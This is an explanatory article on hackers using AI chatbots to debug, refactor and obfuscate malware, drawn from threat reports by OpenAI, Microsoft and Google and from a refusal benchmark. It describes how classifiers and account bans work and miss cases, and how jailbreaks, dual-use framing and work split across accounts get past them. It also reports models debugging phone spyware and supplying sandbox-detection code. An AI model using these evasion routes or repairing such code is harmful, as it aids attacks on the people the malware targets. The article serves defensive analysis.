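# How state and criminal hackers used AI models to debug their own malware

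## Malware, model refusals and developers' threat reports

Hackers working for governments and for criminal groups have used AI models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to repair their own malicious software. These large language models learn from vast amounts of text to answer written requests, and they can correct code as well as prose. A hacker pastes in code that crashes, or that antivirus programs have begun to catch, and asks for a better version. Public knowledge of the practice comes mostly from threat reports, in which an AI developer or a security company describes misuse that it found and stopped. An early one was Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), researched with OpenAI. "Threat actors" is the security industry's term for the people behind such activity, whether they serve an intelligence agency or sell stolen passwords. Google and Anthropic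 later published their own reports.

### The parts of a malicious program

Malware, short for malicious software, usually consists of several programs that depend on one another. A loader is a small program that runs first on a victim's machine and loads the rest. An implant stays on the machine and carries out the attacker's orders. An implant that gives the attacker full remote control is called a remote-access trojan, or RAT. A credential stealer collects saved passwords and the browser cookies that keep people logged in. The attacker uses a command-and-control server, or C2, to send orders to infected machines and receive stolen data. Detection evasion means changing any of this code or how it behaves so that security software does not recognise it.

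OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of accounts with likely links to Russian-speaking criminals, reports that the same users worked on loaders, evasion layers, credential-theft scripts and command-and-control infrastructure. An attacker tends to need most of these at once.

Getting the parts to work together is mostly ordinary software engineering. The implant and the server run on different machines and must use the same message formats and encryption, so changing these at only one end breaks communication between them. The developer does not control the victim's computer, where a different version of Windows or a browser update may break code that worked on the developer's own machine. Malware also runs out of sight, so a failure may leave no error message for the developer to read. Fixing one fault can also bring back a pattern that antivirus software detects. The developer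 therefore has to test the code, change something and test again. Programmers call this debugging, the process of finding and correcting faults that stop a program from working as intended.

The requests that reach AI developers therefore look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a group of Chinese-language users who wanted their client program to handle larger messages without crashing and to move its traffic to an encrypted connection, requests that any web developer might make. A Russian-speaking operator in the same report repeatedly returned to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing.

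### Writing code and repairing it

A user who asks a model to write a program from scratch has to describe what it should do, but a user can supply existing code and ask the model to fix, rework or improve it without mentioning its purpose. This is one reason why models fail to refuse requests to repair malware.

Repair requests come in three kinds, and all of them have innocent versions. A man whose household-budget program crashes whenever a cell is blank wants a fix, and the model adds a check for blank cells. Refactoring restructures or translates working code without changing what it does: a shop might have its stock-counting script translated into a faster programming language and expect exactly the same totals. For detection evasion, picture a small firm whose backup tool copies thousands of files at speed, so that antivirus software mistakes it for ransomware, the kind of malware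 that locks files and demands payment. The firm asks how to stop the alarms. (The proper remedy is to report the mistake to the antivirus company, and a model can say so.)

Security software recognises known malware partly by the form of its code, so translating a malicious program into another programming language may hide it even if its function does not change. A request that the user describes as refactoring can therefore also help malware evade detection.

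### Refusals, classifiers and account bans

Developers use three main safeguards to keep users from getting harmful help: the model's refusals, separate systems that monitor conversations, and action against accounts.

Developers train AI models to refuse requests that the models judge harmful. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a guide for users of its coding tool Codex, gives stealing credentials as an example of a clearly malicious request that the model is trained to refuse. Much security work is less clear-cut because it involves dual-use requests, whose answers can serve both lawful and malicious purposes. A model that refused all of these would be useless to the people who defend networks. Developers use the term over-refusal for declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one.

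In the February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a safety document released with the model, OpenAI described how it tries to support legitimate security work without enabling attacks. The model should help fully with low-risk dual-use work, such as writing or modifying code with a plausible legitimate use. For high-risk dual-use work, such as complex techniques for exploiting software flaws, it should give the most helpful answer it can while withholding the risky detail. It should refuse harmful actions against other people's systems, including working malware and the theft of credentials or data.

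A classifier is a separate automated system that labels prompts or answers as suspicious. OpenAI uses two in sequence. The first is fast and checks only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model reasons about the content, places it in the categories above and determines whether the user may see the answer. On a test set of deliberately hard cases, including some that an earlier version had misclassified, the slower monitor caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have caught and 88.8% of the answers. But only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged, and 24.1% of the answers, belonged in the dangerous categories. Ordinary traffic is easier to classify than these cases. OpenAI accepted the false alarms in order to miss less, and acknowledged that sorting through them can delay the discovery of a real attacker. Outside testers who spent 2,151 hours probing the monitor still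 found 132 cases that it should have blocked but did not.

Developers respond to alarms in different ways. OpenAI has sent some risky traffic to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply when someone may be trying to generate malware, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a newer kind of classifier for higher-risk uses, which monitors patterns in the model's internal activity as it writes. If those patterns suggest harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until a separate check is complete.

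Debugging requests are hard for classifiers to judge because the activity is the same whether or not the program is malware. In its 2026 list of what the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should block, Anthropic categorizes "Malware development, improvement, modification, or debugging" as a prohibited use but "debugging" alone as benign, so the classifier has to identify what the program is for. Detecting malware is not enough, because defenders also paste malicious code into chatbots, and Anthropic counts malware reverse engineering, the study of a malicious program to learn how it works, as benign.

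Account-level enforcement means judging users on their pattern of activity over many conversations. OpenAI continually assesses each account, using strikes and expert review of serious cases. It may warn the user, restrict the account, or ban it. By September 2026, OpenAI also had an intermediate step in which the model refuses accounts it considers higher risk most of the dual-use help that it would give to others.

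This layer matters most against a user who splits a job into small, innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI called that risk "under-studied" in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, and the Astra card adds that people can spread the pieces over several accounts and products. A ban then works only if investigators have first connected the accounts.

Enforcement gets harder when a customer builds its own service on a developer's model, since one account may carry the traffic of thousands of people. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for such customers, asks them to attach an identifier for each end user so that the company can cut off one suspicious person. Otherwise, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests for customers whose agreements provide that it retains none of their data.

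Both companies loosen the safeguards for security professionals who verify their identity. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three levels of access, the lowest of which covers malware analysis. Members must generally let the company retain their data so it can monitor for misuse.

Many of OpenAI's additional safeguards are recent. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as having "High" cyber capability, the rating that required them. In its malware cases, OpenAI's October 2025 report focuses on refusals and banned accounts.

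### How a threat report comes about

Some investigations begin outside the AI company. In early 2024, Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them tied to states, so it already knew many of the servers and online identities they used. Microsoft shared information about activity from that infrastructure with OpenAI, which could then look for the same actors among its own users. Other investigations begin with the developer's own monitoring, when an account triggers enough alerts for a person to review it.

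Investigators can see the prompts and answers on their own service, any code or documents the user supplied, the account's email address and the hours when it is active. They rarely need to judge a prompt on its own. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and it looks for patterns of behaviour across them.

Attribution, or deciding who is behind an account, relies on clues that vary widely in strength. In the October 2025 cases, OpenAI had strong clues about some accounts. Russian-speaking users posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups, and the email address used to register one of the Chinese-language accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware. The evidence was weaker for a set of Korean-language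 accounts. Their language, working hours and overlap with a report by the security company Trellix were consistent with North Korean hackers, but OpenAI declined to make the attribution itself. Outside malware, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes prompts in Chinese and vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but investigators could not establish which institution the operators of one of the two groups belonged to.

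An AI developer can read the code that its model repaired, but it usually cannot tell whether anyone ran that code, against whom, or with what result. In the Russian-speaking case, OpenAI stated that it could not independently verify any activity off its platform. Developers also cannot see how their users work with other companies' models. The Chinese-language group asked ChatGPT about automating more of its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and OpenAI could not confirm whether the group did so. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform.

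The developer then bans the accounts, shares technical traces with other companies and writes up some of the cases. OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations in 2024 by that October, according to its *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), and over 40 networks in all by October 2025. Both totals include propaganda, and the later one also includes scams, so they don't measure malware work. They also leave out anyone OpenAI didn't detect.

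OpenAI's October 2025 case studies describe the actor, the actor's behaviour, the "completions" (what the model produced) and the impact, in that order. The impact section includes a judgement of uplift, which is how much more a person can do, or how much faster, with an AI model than with the other tools available. The same model can therefore give less uplift as other tools improve. In Anthropic's worked example, a model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, gives an attacker a large gain in December 2021 but none today, because every scanner now detects it.

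To make cases comparable, Microsoft proposed a common set of labels in 2024. It modelled them on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and OpenAI later referred to its version as the "LLM ATT&CK framework". LLM stands for large language model. Four of Microsoft's nine labels bear directly on malicious code:

| Label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| LLM-aided development | Using a model at any stage of building a tool or program, malware included |
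| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Generating or refining scripts, including basic troubleshooting |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating or refining payloads, the code that an attacker delivers to a target |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity blend in with normal behaviour or traffic |

None of the labels distinguishes requests to repair existing code from requests to write something new, so anyone who wants to know how often hackers brought their own code for repair has to read the case descriptions. Microsoft filed one group's requests to identify and resolve coding errors under scripting, although "LLM-aided development" would have fit at least as well. In October 2025, OpenAI put the building of C2 systems under payload crafting in the Chinese-language case and under "infrastructure profiling", which is not one of Microsoft's nine labels, in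 the Russian-speaking case.

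## 2022 to February 2024: from forum posts to the first named state groups

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, many security researchers feared that it would write malware for people who could not write it themselves. The security company Check Point supported this fear in December, when its researchers had the chatbot produce every step of an attack, from the phishing email to a program that took orders in English on the victim's machine. They then looked for people doing the same on underground forums, where criminals trade tools and stolen data.

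Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* (2023) describes three cases, all posted in the last eleven days of December 2022. Sergey Shykevich, a threat intelligence manager at the company, told SC Media that he had not expected to see malicious tools "within two to three weeks".

One forum member had been asking ChatGPT to recreate malware that security researchers had described in publications. He shared a program that collected common types of file from a computer and sent them to a server. Check Point confirmed that the program worked but was basic. It sent the stolen files unencrypted, so other people might get hold of them. Another member posted code that fetched cryptocurrency prices for an illegal marketplace, which was not malware.

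The third case comes closest to a request to fix existing code. On 21 December a member called USDoD posted a script for encrypting files and said it was the first he had created. When someone remarked that the code looked like OpenAI's, he replied that the tool had given him a "nice [helping] hand to finish the script". "Finish" suggests that he had already written part of it. But Check Point described the script as created with OpenAI's tool, and without his conversation with the tool, nobody can tell how much he wrote himself.

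The result was a jumble of encryption, decryption and signing functions that could have served harmless purposes. Check Point judged that it could become ransomware if someone fixed its "script and syntax problems", so part of the remaining work was debugging. USDoD had limited technical skill but was a well-regarded seller of stolen databases. Check Point concluded that many of the criminals using ChatGPT had no development skills. That description fits USDoD better than the criminal who wrote the file stealer, who had earlier shared a phishing program and several attack scripts.

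### Two official assessments in March 2023

In *ChatGPT and large language models* (2023), David C and Paul J, two technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, rated the risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware as low. The models of the time sounded convincing even when they were wrong, and a beginner might not notice the errors. An expert could save time by using a model and checking its answers. For complex malware, the directors thought even an expert would do better to start from scratch than to correct the model's attempt, though they expected this to change as models improved. They also pointed out that the companies running the models would probably store an attacker's questions.

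Europol, the European Union's police agency, published its own assessment, *ChatGPT* (2023), two weeks later, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. The assessment drew on workshops with Europol's specialists rather than on criminal cases. The specialists had identified a range of criminal uses for the previous model, GPT-3.5, and found that all of them still worked with GPT-4. Europol noted that the new model was better at "fixing programming mistakes" and called this an invaluable resource for a criminal with little technical knowledge. It added that a more advanced criminal could use the model to refine existing methods.

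Europol also observed that the safeguards against malicious code worked only if the model "understands what it is doing". Together, the two remarks come close to explaining why models repair malware, although Europol did not connect them. It made them a year before any AI developer reported a case.

### What criminals did with it in 2023

The two agencies disagreed about beginners, and most of the evidence from the rest of the year supports the British view. In November 2023 the security company Sophos published *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of four criminal forums, two in Russian and two in English. It found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of the forums, compared with almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a comparable period. Members had shared some AI-generated malware, including remote-access trojans and programs that record what a victim types, but none of it was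 novel or sophisticated. Unskilled members often failed to get past the model's refusals, or got code but could not understand its errors.

Members reported more success using models for dull programming work, such as producing test data and porting libraries (ready-made collections of code) to other programming languages. The results sometimes needed correcting by hand, which is no great obstacle for someone who can program.

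Some of the more cautious members avoided the chatbots. One suspected that Microsoft might use the code people submitted to improve its antivirus testing. Another wondered whether the police could see ChatGPT queries, and who would be the first person caught that way. Anyone who shared these worries would be less likely to show up in an AI developer's records. Sophos warned that four forums do not represent all criminals and that there might be livelier discussions in less visible channels.

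A company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou reported on 20 November 2023 that ransomware had disabled its systems and that the attackers wanted 20,000 Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. Police arrested four people within two weeks. According to the South China Morning Post, which cited the state news agency Xinhua, they admitted to writing versions of the ransomware and "optimising the program with the help of ChatGPT". Global Times' *Criminal suspects using ChatGPT to blackmail arrested in E China's Hangzhou* (2023) adds that all four had qualifications in network security and had worked for large internet companies.

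This looks like skilled people improving malware they had written themselves, and unlike the forum posts, it involved a real victim. But "optimising" might mean removing a fault or just making the program faster, and the suspects might well have managed without help.

The other case supports the original fear. Around March 2023, a man in Kawasaki, Japan, used several generative AI services to create ransomware. He told police he hoped to make easy money. Trend Micro's *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024), a Japanese-language analysis of the case, stresses that he had no background in IT. Police arrested him in May 2024, and in October a court gave him a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years. Prosecutors said he had used an "unofficial version" of ChatGPT, so his success shows little about how well OpenAI's refusals worked.

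Later research using far more evidence supports what Sophos found. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. It found that AI was replacing older habits such as pasting in other people's code, checking for errors and looking things up in cheat sheets. The people who used AI this way were largely skilled already, while beginners got little from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. The study did not cover state hackers. The first public evidence of their AI use came from AI companies.

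### The five groups of February 2024

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had shut down accounts belonging to five state-linked hacking groups. Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, told Reuters that this was one of the first times, if not the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how such hackers used its technology. Microsoft's report profiled each group at some length, while OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) gave each a sentence. The table combines the two reports, which do not always mention the same things.

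| Group | Linked to | Scripting or coding help | Error fixing | Detection evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Yes | Troubleshooting technical problems | Not reported |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Yes | Troubleshooting errors | Yes |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI | Not reported |
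| Salmon Typhoon | China | Yes | Yes, according to Microsoft | Asked how to hide running programs |

Forest Blizzard, better known as Fancy Bear, mostly researched satellite communications and radar, which may have related to the war in Ukraine. Its programming requests were for routine scripts to handle files, select data or run several tasks at once. Emerald Sleet tricks experts on North Korea into sharing their views, often by posing as an academic institution. It also wanted basic scripts and help troubleshooting web technologies. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI connected these requests to malware.

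Microsoft already knew Crimson Sandstorm for malware built with .NET, a common programming framework, and reported that the group had asked the models about .NET development and troubleshooting errors. These requests may have been for debugging its malware, but Microsoft did not say so, and OpenAI described the scripting help as related to app and web development. The group also tried to get help with code that would avoid detection and asked how to turn off antivirus software. Neither company disclosed whether the model complied.

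OpenAI's one sentence on Charcoal Typhoon lists "debug code and generate scripts" among the group's uses of AI. Microsoft's longer profile leaves out the debugging and reports only that the group generated and refined scripts, possibly to automate its operations, and asked about commands typical of hackers already inside a network.

OpenAI wrote that Salmon Typhoon used its services to "assist with coding", but left out details that Microsoft included. In a single entry on scripting, Microsoft reported that the group used models "to identify and resolve coding errors" and also asked for help developing code "with potential malicious intent", which the model declined to give. This is the first official sign of a difference between how models responded to requests to repair code and requests to write malware.

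Microsoft did not disclose whether the faulty code was malicious. If it was harmless, the model responded properly both times. It is also unclear whether the refused request was for a new program, since "developing" could mean working on an existing one. The entry establishes only that a group with a history of deploying malware could get its coding errors fixed by a model that refused a request when it looked malicious.

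### What the companies concluded and what they left out

Both companies thought the hackers had gained little. Microsoft had seen no "particularly novel or unique" techniques that depended on AI, and no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely. Tom Burt, its vice president for customer security, said the hackers were using the technology "like any other user". OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". It wrote that this agreed with earlier tests in which outside experts had compared GPT-4 with publicly available non-AI tools.

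These are probably the tests summarised in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The experts focused on finding and exploiting software flaws and on social engineering, which means manipulating people into helping an attacker. GPT-4 did poorly at building exploits and was no better than existing tools at reconnaissance or at moving through a network. OpenAI attributed these weaknesses to GPT-4's tendency to make things up and the limited amount of text it could take in at once.

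That is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could not run an attack, but weaker evidence about code repair, which neither line of testing measured directly. Made-up answers may do less harm in code repair, because a programmer can run the corrected code and see whether it works. The experience of criminals in 2023 suggests that such help was a real but modest gain that mostly saved time for people who could already program, so "incremental" is a fair description, at least for the models of the time.

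Outsiders could not check the companies' account, because the companies published no prompts, answers or code, and did not say how many requests the hackers made or what share the models refused. Raphael Satter reported in the Reuters story on the disclosure, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran* (2024), that neither Burt nor Rotsted would discuss the volume of activity or how many accounts they had suspended. Salmon Typhoon's refused requests may therefore have been a small part of what it asked for or most of it. Microsoft also called the five groups "a sample", and it had found them by starting from attackers it already tracked, so the disclosure does not show how common the practice was among hackers in general.

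Microsoft banned the state-backed groups it tracked from its AI products and promised to notify other AI providers when it found such a group on their services. Burt told Satter that the company did not want these groups to have the technology, whether or not they had broken a law or the terms of service. Banning groups instead of judging each request was sensible for code repair, since a request to correct a coding error may break no rule. But the ban could only work against groups that investigators had already identified.

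Microsoft did not apply its labels for development or payload crafting to any of the five groups. Two years later, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) listed generating and debugging malware among hackers' uses of language models.

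## October 2024 to February 2025: unfinished malware brought to chatbots for repair

When Microsoft and OpenAI exposed five state-linked groups in February 2024, they left it unclear whether the errors the hackers asked about were in malware. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations*, published on 9 October 2024, describes a case in which the errors were in malware. The report covers three hacking groups that used ChatGPT and a larger number of propaganda operations. One of the hacking groups, the Iran-based STORM-0817, was building a program to spy on people's phones and brought the unfinished code to ChatGPT for debugging.

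### STORM-0817 and its phone-surveillance program

OpenAI found the accounts after a tip and attributed them to STORM-0817 based on what it called a credible source. It believed nobody had publicly identified this actor as a user of AI models before.

The operators wanted help with both the program that would run on Android phones and the C2 server that would receive the data it collected. OpenAI could tell from the code they pasted into their prompts that the phone program could retrieve contacts, call logs, browsing history, the phone's location, screenshots and a list of installed apps. It could also collect photos and other media, PDF files and spreadsheets, as well as downloaded files, including those sent through WhatsApp and another messaging app, IMO. WhatsApp encrypts files in transit between phones, but the program could read them after they arrived.

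OpenAI called the malware "relatively rudimentary" and its surveillance functions standard. It was also unfinished. OpenAI published the internal names of two Android apps that used the code. One begins with "com.example", the placeholder that Google's development software suggests for a new project. The other contains the Persian word for cooking, so the operators may have planned to disguise the malware as a recipe app, though OpenAI did not suggest this.

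The operators used ChatGPT to help develop the server code that handles connections from infected phones. Several of the server's files had names matching types of data the phone program collected, such as contacts, call logs and PDFs. OpenAI observed work on both parts of the spying system while the operators were still connecting them.

The same operators asked for help debugging a script that took an Instagram username and tried to retrieve details of every follower. They appear to have tested it on an Iranian journalist who was critical of the government. A marketing company might want a similar script, so a request to debug it would look harmless to anyone who did not recognise the journalist's name. The operators also used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of staff at Pakistan's National Center for Cyber Security into Persian, and they researched a related forensics laboratory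 that supports the Pakistani military.

OpenAI wrote that the actor "used our models to debug malware", which implies that ChatGPT gave at least some help, and it mentioned no refusals in this case. It did not disclose which faults the operators asked about or how many of the answers worked. Some requests may have concerned a database error or a crash and included no suspicious code. Others must have revealed more, since investigators could tell from the pasted snippets that the program collected call logs and screenshots.

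OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical traces with other companies. It repeated its February judgement that its models offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond public tools that don't use AI. That comparison suits tasks such as researching a well-known software flaw, which a search engine can help with, or getting simple phone spyware, which is available ready-made. It suits debugging less well, because a search engine is much less useful for finding a fault in code that only its author has seen. The operators probably gained time more than ability, and OpenAI did not estimate how much they gained.

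### Smaller repairs for SweetSpecter and CyberAv3ngers

In May 2024 a credible source warned OpenAI that SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group, was sending phishing emails to OpenAI employees. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages, and the attachment would have installed a remote-access trojan. OpenAI's security systems blocked the emails sent to work accounts.

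Investigators then found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the phishing campaign. According to OpenAI, their users wanted help debugging an extension for a cybersecurity tool and part of a larger system for sending text messages to numbers the attacker chose. OpenAI did not report that they asked ChatGPT to debug the trojan itself.

CyberAv3ngers, which public reports link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, attacks computers that control industrial equipment, and its targets have included a water authority in Pennsylvania. Most of the group's questions to ChatGPT were ones an attacker would once have typed into a search engine, but its users also asked why a short script returned an error. They also asked the model to obfuscate some code they supplied, which means making it hard to read without changing what it does. Hackers obfuscate code to hide malware, but software companies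 also do it to make their products harder to copy. OpenAI classified the request as detection evasion, but did not disclose what the code was for or whether the model complied.

### Google's study of Gemini users

OpenAI's three cases give little indication of how widespread such requests were. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, covers many more groups. Google's analysts took technical traces of government-backed groups they already tracked and looked for matching activity on Gemini, the company's chatbot. They then examined the prompts, partly with the help of a language model. A Google spokesperson said in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* that the company had done the research over the course of 2024.

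The analysts identified hacking groups from more than 20 countries, but they looked only at the Gemini web application, so the study leaves out anyone who reached the model through their own software. It covers state-backed hackers and propagandists but not ordinary criminals' prompts. Google did not disclose how many prompts it examined or what share of them Gemini refused. Like Microsoft a year earlier, Google could find only groups it already knew how to recognise.

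Google listed coding help first among the hackers' main uses of AI, and this help included troubleshooting and "converting or rewriting existing code". The table gives examples from the four countries that Google discussed in detail.

| Country | Groups seen using Gemini | Troubleshooting | Reworking existing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | More than 10 | Error messages; a script for a program-analysis tool | Modifying assembly code, which is close to a processor's own instructions |
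| China | More than 20 | Tools for working inside other people's networks | Turning compiled Python back into readable code |
| North Korea | 9 | Errors in encryption code | Translating part of a credential stealer into another language |
| Russia | 3 | None reported | Translating public malware; adding encryption to supplied code |

Iranian groups used Gemini most, but not mainly for programming. APT42, a group that specialises in phishing, accounted for more than 30% of their activity and wanted help researching targets and writing convincing messages. The script that an Iranian group asked Gemini to debug was for Ghidra, a free tool for taking compiled programs apart. Defenders use it to study malware, and attackers can use it to look for flaws in software.

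Google compared the Chinese groups to "an IT admin seeking to streamline, troubleshoot, or automate their tasks". One asked for help with Impacket, a Python toolkit for working with network protocols. Google noted that people commonly use Impacket for harmless purposes, but judged this use malicious because of who was asking. Another group could not get Chinese characters to display properly in a program for opening shared files on other computers. These hackers were repairing ordinary tools rather than malware, and without information about the account, there would have been little reason for a model to refuse.

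One Chinese group gave Gemini Python code that someone had already partly taken apart and asked it to make the code readable. Google could not tell why, but the group may have been studying somebody else's program rather than improving its own.

North Korean groups came closer to what STORM-0817 was doing. One asked Gemini for code to record from a webcam and kept returning to the problem after Gemini had provided several versions, which Google took as a possible sign of frustration. Another asked for code to detect a sandbox, an isolated machine on which security software runs a suspicious program to see what it does. Malware that detects a sandbox can hide its harmful behaviour until it is running elsewhere. Gemini supplied short pieces of code for simple checks. The same group also asked for help with Java errors it got when adding standard encryption to a program.

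Google saw little use of Gemini by Russian groups, and most of it appeared harmless. But one group made some of the most direct requests in the study, asking Gemini to rewrite publicly available malware in another programming language, add encryption to code the group supplied, and explain how a piece of malicious code worked. The rewrite would count as refactoring, but it could also have helped the malware evade detection. Google did not say how Gemini responded.

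To explain the low Russian numbers, Google suggested that the groups might be avoiding Western platforms where someone could monitor them, running models on their own machines, or using a different company's chatbot. Criminals on the forums that Sophos studied in 2023 had also worried about being watched. If caution explains the Russian numbers, Google's study undercounts the most careful hackers, who may well be among the most skilled.

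### What Gemini refused

The clearest refusals in Google's study came when users asked for something openly malicious. Some pasted in publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and added an instruction, such as to write ransomware. Gemini refused. Others rephrased or resent refused requests, also without success. One group used a jailbreak to ask for a tool that floods a website with traffic until it fails, and abandoned the session when Gemini refused.

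The same group used another jailbreak to ask Gemini for code that would encode the text in a file and write the result into an executable program. Gemini provided Python code that converted text between two common encodings, but refused when the group asked for the same code in VBScript, a Windows scripting language. Such a conversion is harmless in either language. Google did not explain the refusal, which may have been related to VBScript's long history in malicious attachments or to the rest of the conversation.

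Gemini also refused to help with attacks on Google's own products, including coding a credential stealer for the Chrome browser. Google wrote that in these cases Gemini had produced nothing that "could plausibly be used in a successful malicious campaign". This may cover the North Korean request to translate part of a Chrome credential stealer, but Google did not report that request's outcome separately. The sandbox checks are harder to reconcile with any broad claim that Gemini withheld useful material, because even simple checks are obviously useful to malware developers.

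Alex Delamotte, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told TechTarget that hackers were "readily using these models to generate code that is not inherently malicious". Her example was a Chinese group that had Gemini write code for reading a Windows computer's activity log remotely. She compared this to how red teams, professional testers who attack a client's systems with permission, save time by using open-source code. If she is right, a record of refusals is a poor guide to how much help a group received, because much of what the group needs would never trigger a refusal.

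Google concluded that AI was useful to hackers but "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It let them work faster and in greater volume, but Google had seen no novel capabilities. Sergey Shykevich of Check Point, which had reported the first forum cases two years earlier, told TechTarget that the company's findings were much the same.

Google compared AI's role for skilled hackers to that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that professional testers use to simulate attacks. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because criminals have also used both toolkits widely, mostly to save themselves work they already knew how to do.

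Venables and Kiel (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, a newsletter from Google's cloud business, went further and credited Gemini's safeguards with preventing more disruptive uses. The study does not establish this because, although it reports that Gemini refused certain requests and that Google saw no novel attacks, it does not show what the same groups would have achieved with an unrestricted model. The overall assessment was outdated by November, when Google (2025) reported AI-enabled malware in active operations.

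### Accounts linked to North Korea

OpenAI's update of 21 February 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a set of accounts "potentially associated" with North Korean hackers. Some behaved like Emerald Sleet, the group that had asked for basic scripts and troubleshooting a year earlier. Others may have belonged to an actor that a credible source had linked to APT38, a group known for stealing money for the North Korean state.

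Many of their requests concerned publicly available code. The users developed and debugged a program that tried one password after another to break into Windows computers through Remote Desktop, a feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. They also researched open-source remote administration tools and discussed disguising payloads. OpenAI wrote that the model's answers "either did not offer any novel capability or were refusals", but did not say which requests the model had refused.

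One user was debugging ways to make a program start automatically on a Mac. Ordinary apps do this too, but malware depends on it to survive a restart. Apparently without meaning to, the user revealed web addresses where compiled programs could be downloaded. Security companies appeared not to know about them. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service that shares its results with the security industry, and several companies' products then began to detect the programs reliably.

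OpenAI's wording is not entirely clear about whether the addresses, the programs or both had been unknown, but the later detections suggest that antivirus products had been missing the programs. OpenAI did not say what the programs did or whether anyone had already downloaded them. Since the programs were online and ready for delivery, the hackers may already have used them.

The same update describes users, probably in China, who had ChatGPT debug a tool for monitoring social media rather than malware. The users said it sent reports on protests in Western countries to the Chinese security services. The tool appeared to run on other companies' models, most often a version of Meta's Llama that anyone can download, and OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed it.

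People used false identities to get jobs at Western companies, in a pattern that resembled known North Korean schemes, and then had ChatGPT write and troubleshoot code for their new employers. There was presumably nothing wrong with the code, and inspecting it would not have revealed that the people who requested it were using false identities.

### What had changed since February 2024

By February 2025 there was public evidence, mainly from the case of STORM-0817, that a hacking group had brought its own malware to a chatbot for repair. The Russian group in Google's study, by contrast, brought malware that other people had published. The Chinese groups mostly wanted help with existing tools, and much of the code in the North Korean accounts was open source.

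The hackers may not have changed their habits much, since some of the apparent change may come from better detection and fuller disclosure. OpenAI's first disclosure was too brief to rule out that the code Charcoal Typhoon debugged was also malware. By October, OpenAI was publishing more detailed case studies and reported that new AI tools had cut some steps of its investigations from days to minutes.

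Seeing malware this early was also new. OpenAI observed that threat actors most often used its models in an "intermediate phase", after getting basics such as email accounts but before releasing finished malware or propaganda, and it gave STORM-0817's debugging as an example. An antivirus company usually examines a program only after someone has sent it to a victim. OpenAI saw STORM-0817's program and server while the operators were still testing them, and could warn other companies before the system was fully operational. It probably saw the North Korean accounts' programs later in the process, since they were already online.

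OpenAI found STORM-0817, SweetSpecter, CyberAv3ngers and the North Korean accounts through outside tips, not through their debugging requests. It examined the code they had pasted in only after finding them.

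## Why a model that refuses to write malware may still repair it

The threat reports of 2024 and early 2025 describe models that refused to write malware and models that helped to debug it. They offer little explanation for the difference and give no refusal rates. Academic researchers have measured refusals by giving models known malware and counting how often they decline to work on it.

### A test built from real malware

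In *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind. They collected 392 malware-related repositories from GitHub, where programmers share code, and used them to write 473 requests. In 282 requests, they described a malicious program in words and asked the model to write it (the text-to-code scenario). In the other 191, they pasted in malicious code for the model to work on (the code-to-code scenario).

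In 100 of the code-to-code requests, the model had to complete a program. The researchers had usually cut out one function or a few lines (3.8 on average) and left a comment describing what the missing part did. In the other 91, the model had to translate a whole program into another programming language.

The researchers tried the requests on ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and nine smaller models that anyone can download, including several versions of Meta's Llama. ChatGPT-4 then graded all 5,203 answers. The researchers checked 269 of the grades by hand and agreed with 237 (about 88%). Nearly all the disagreements were over answers they considered unclear.

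| What the model received | Average refusal rate, 11 models | ChatGPT-4's refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A description containing a malicious keyword | 60.8% | 75.0% |
| A description without such a keyword | 28.4% | 35.3% |
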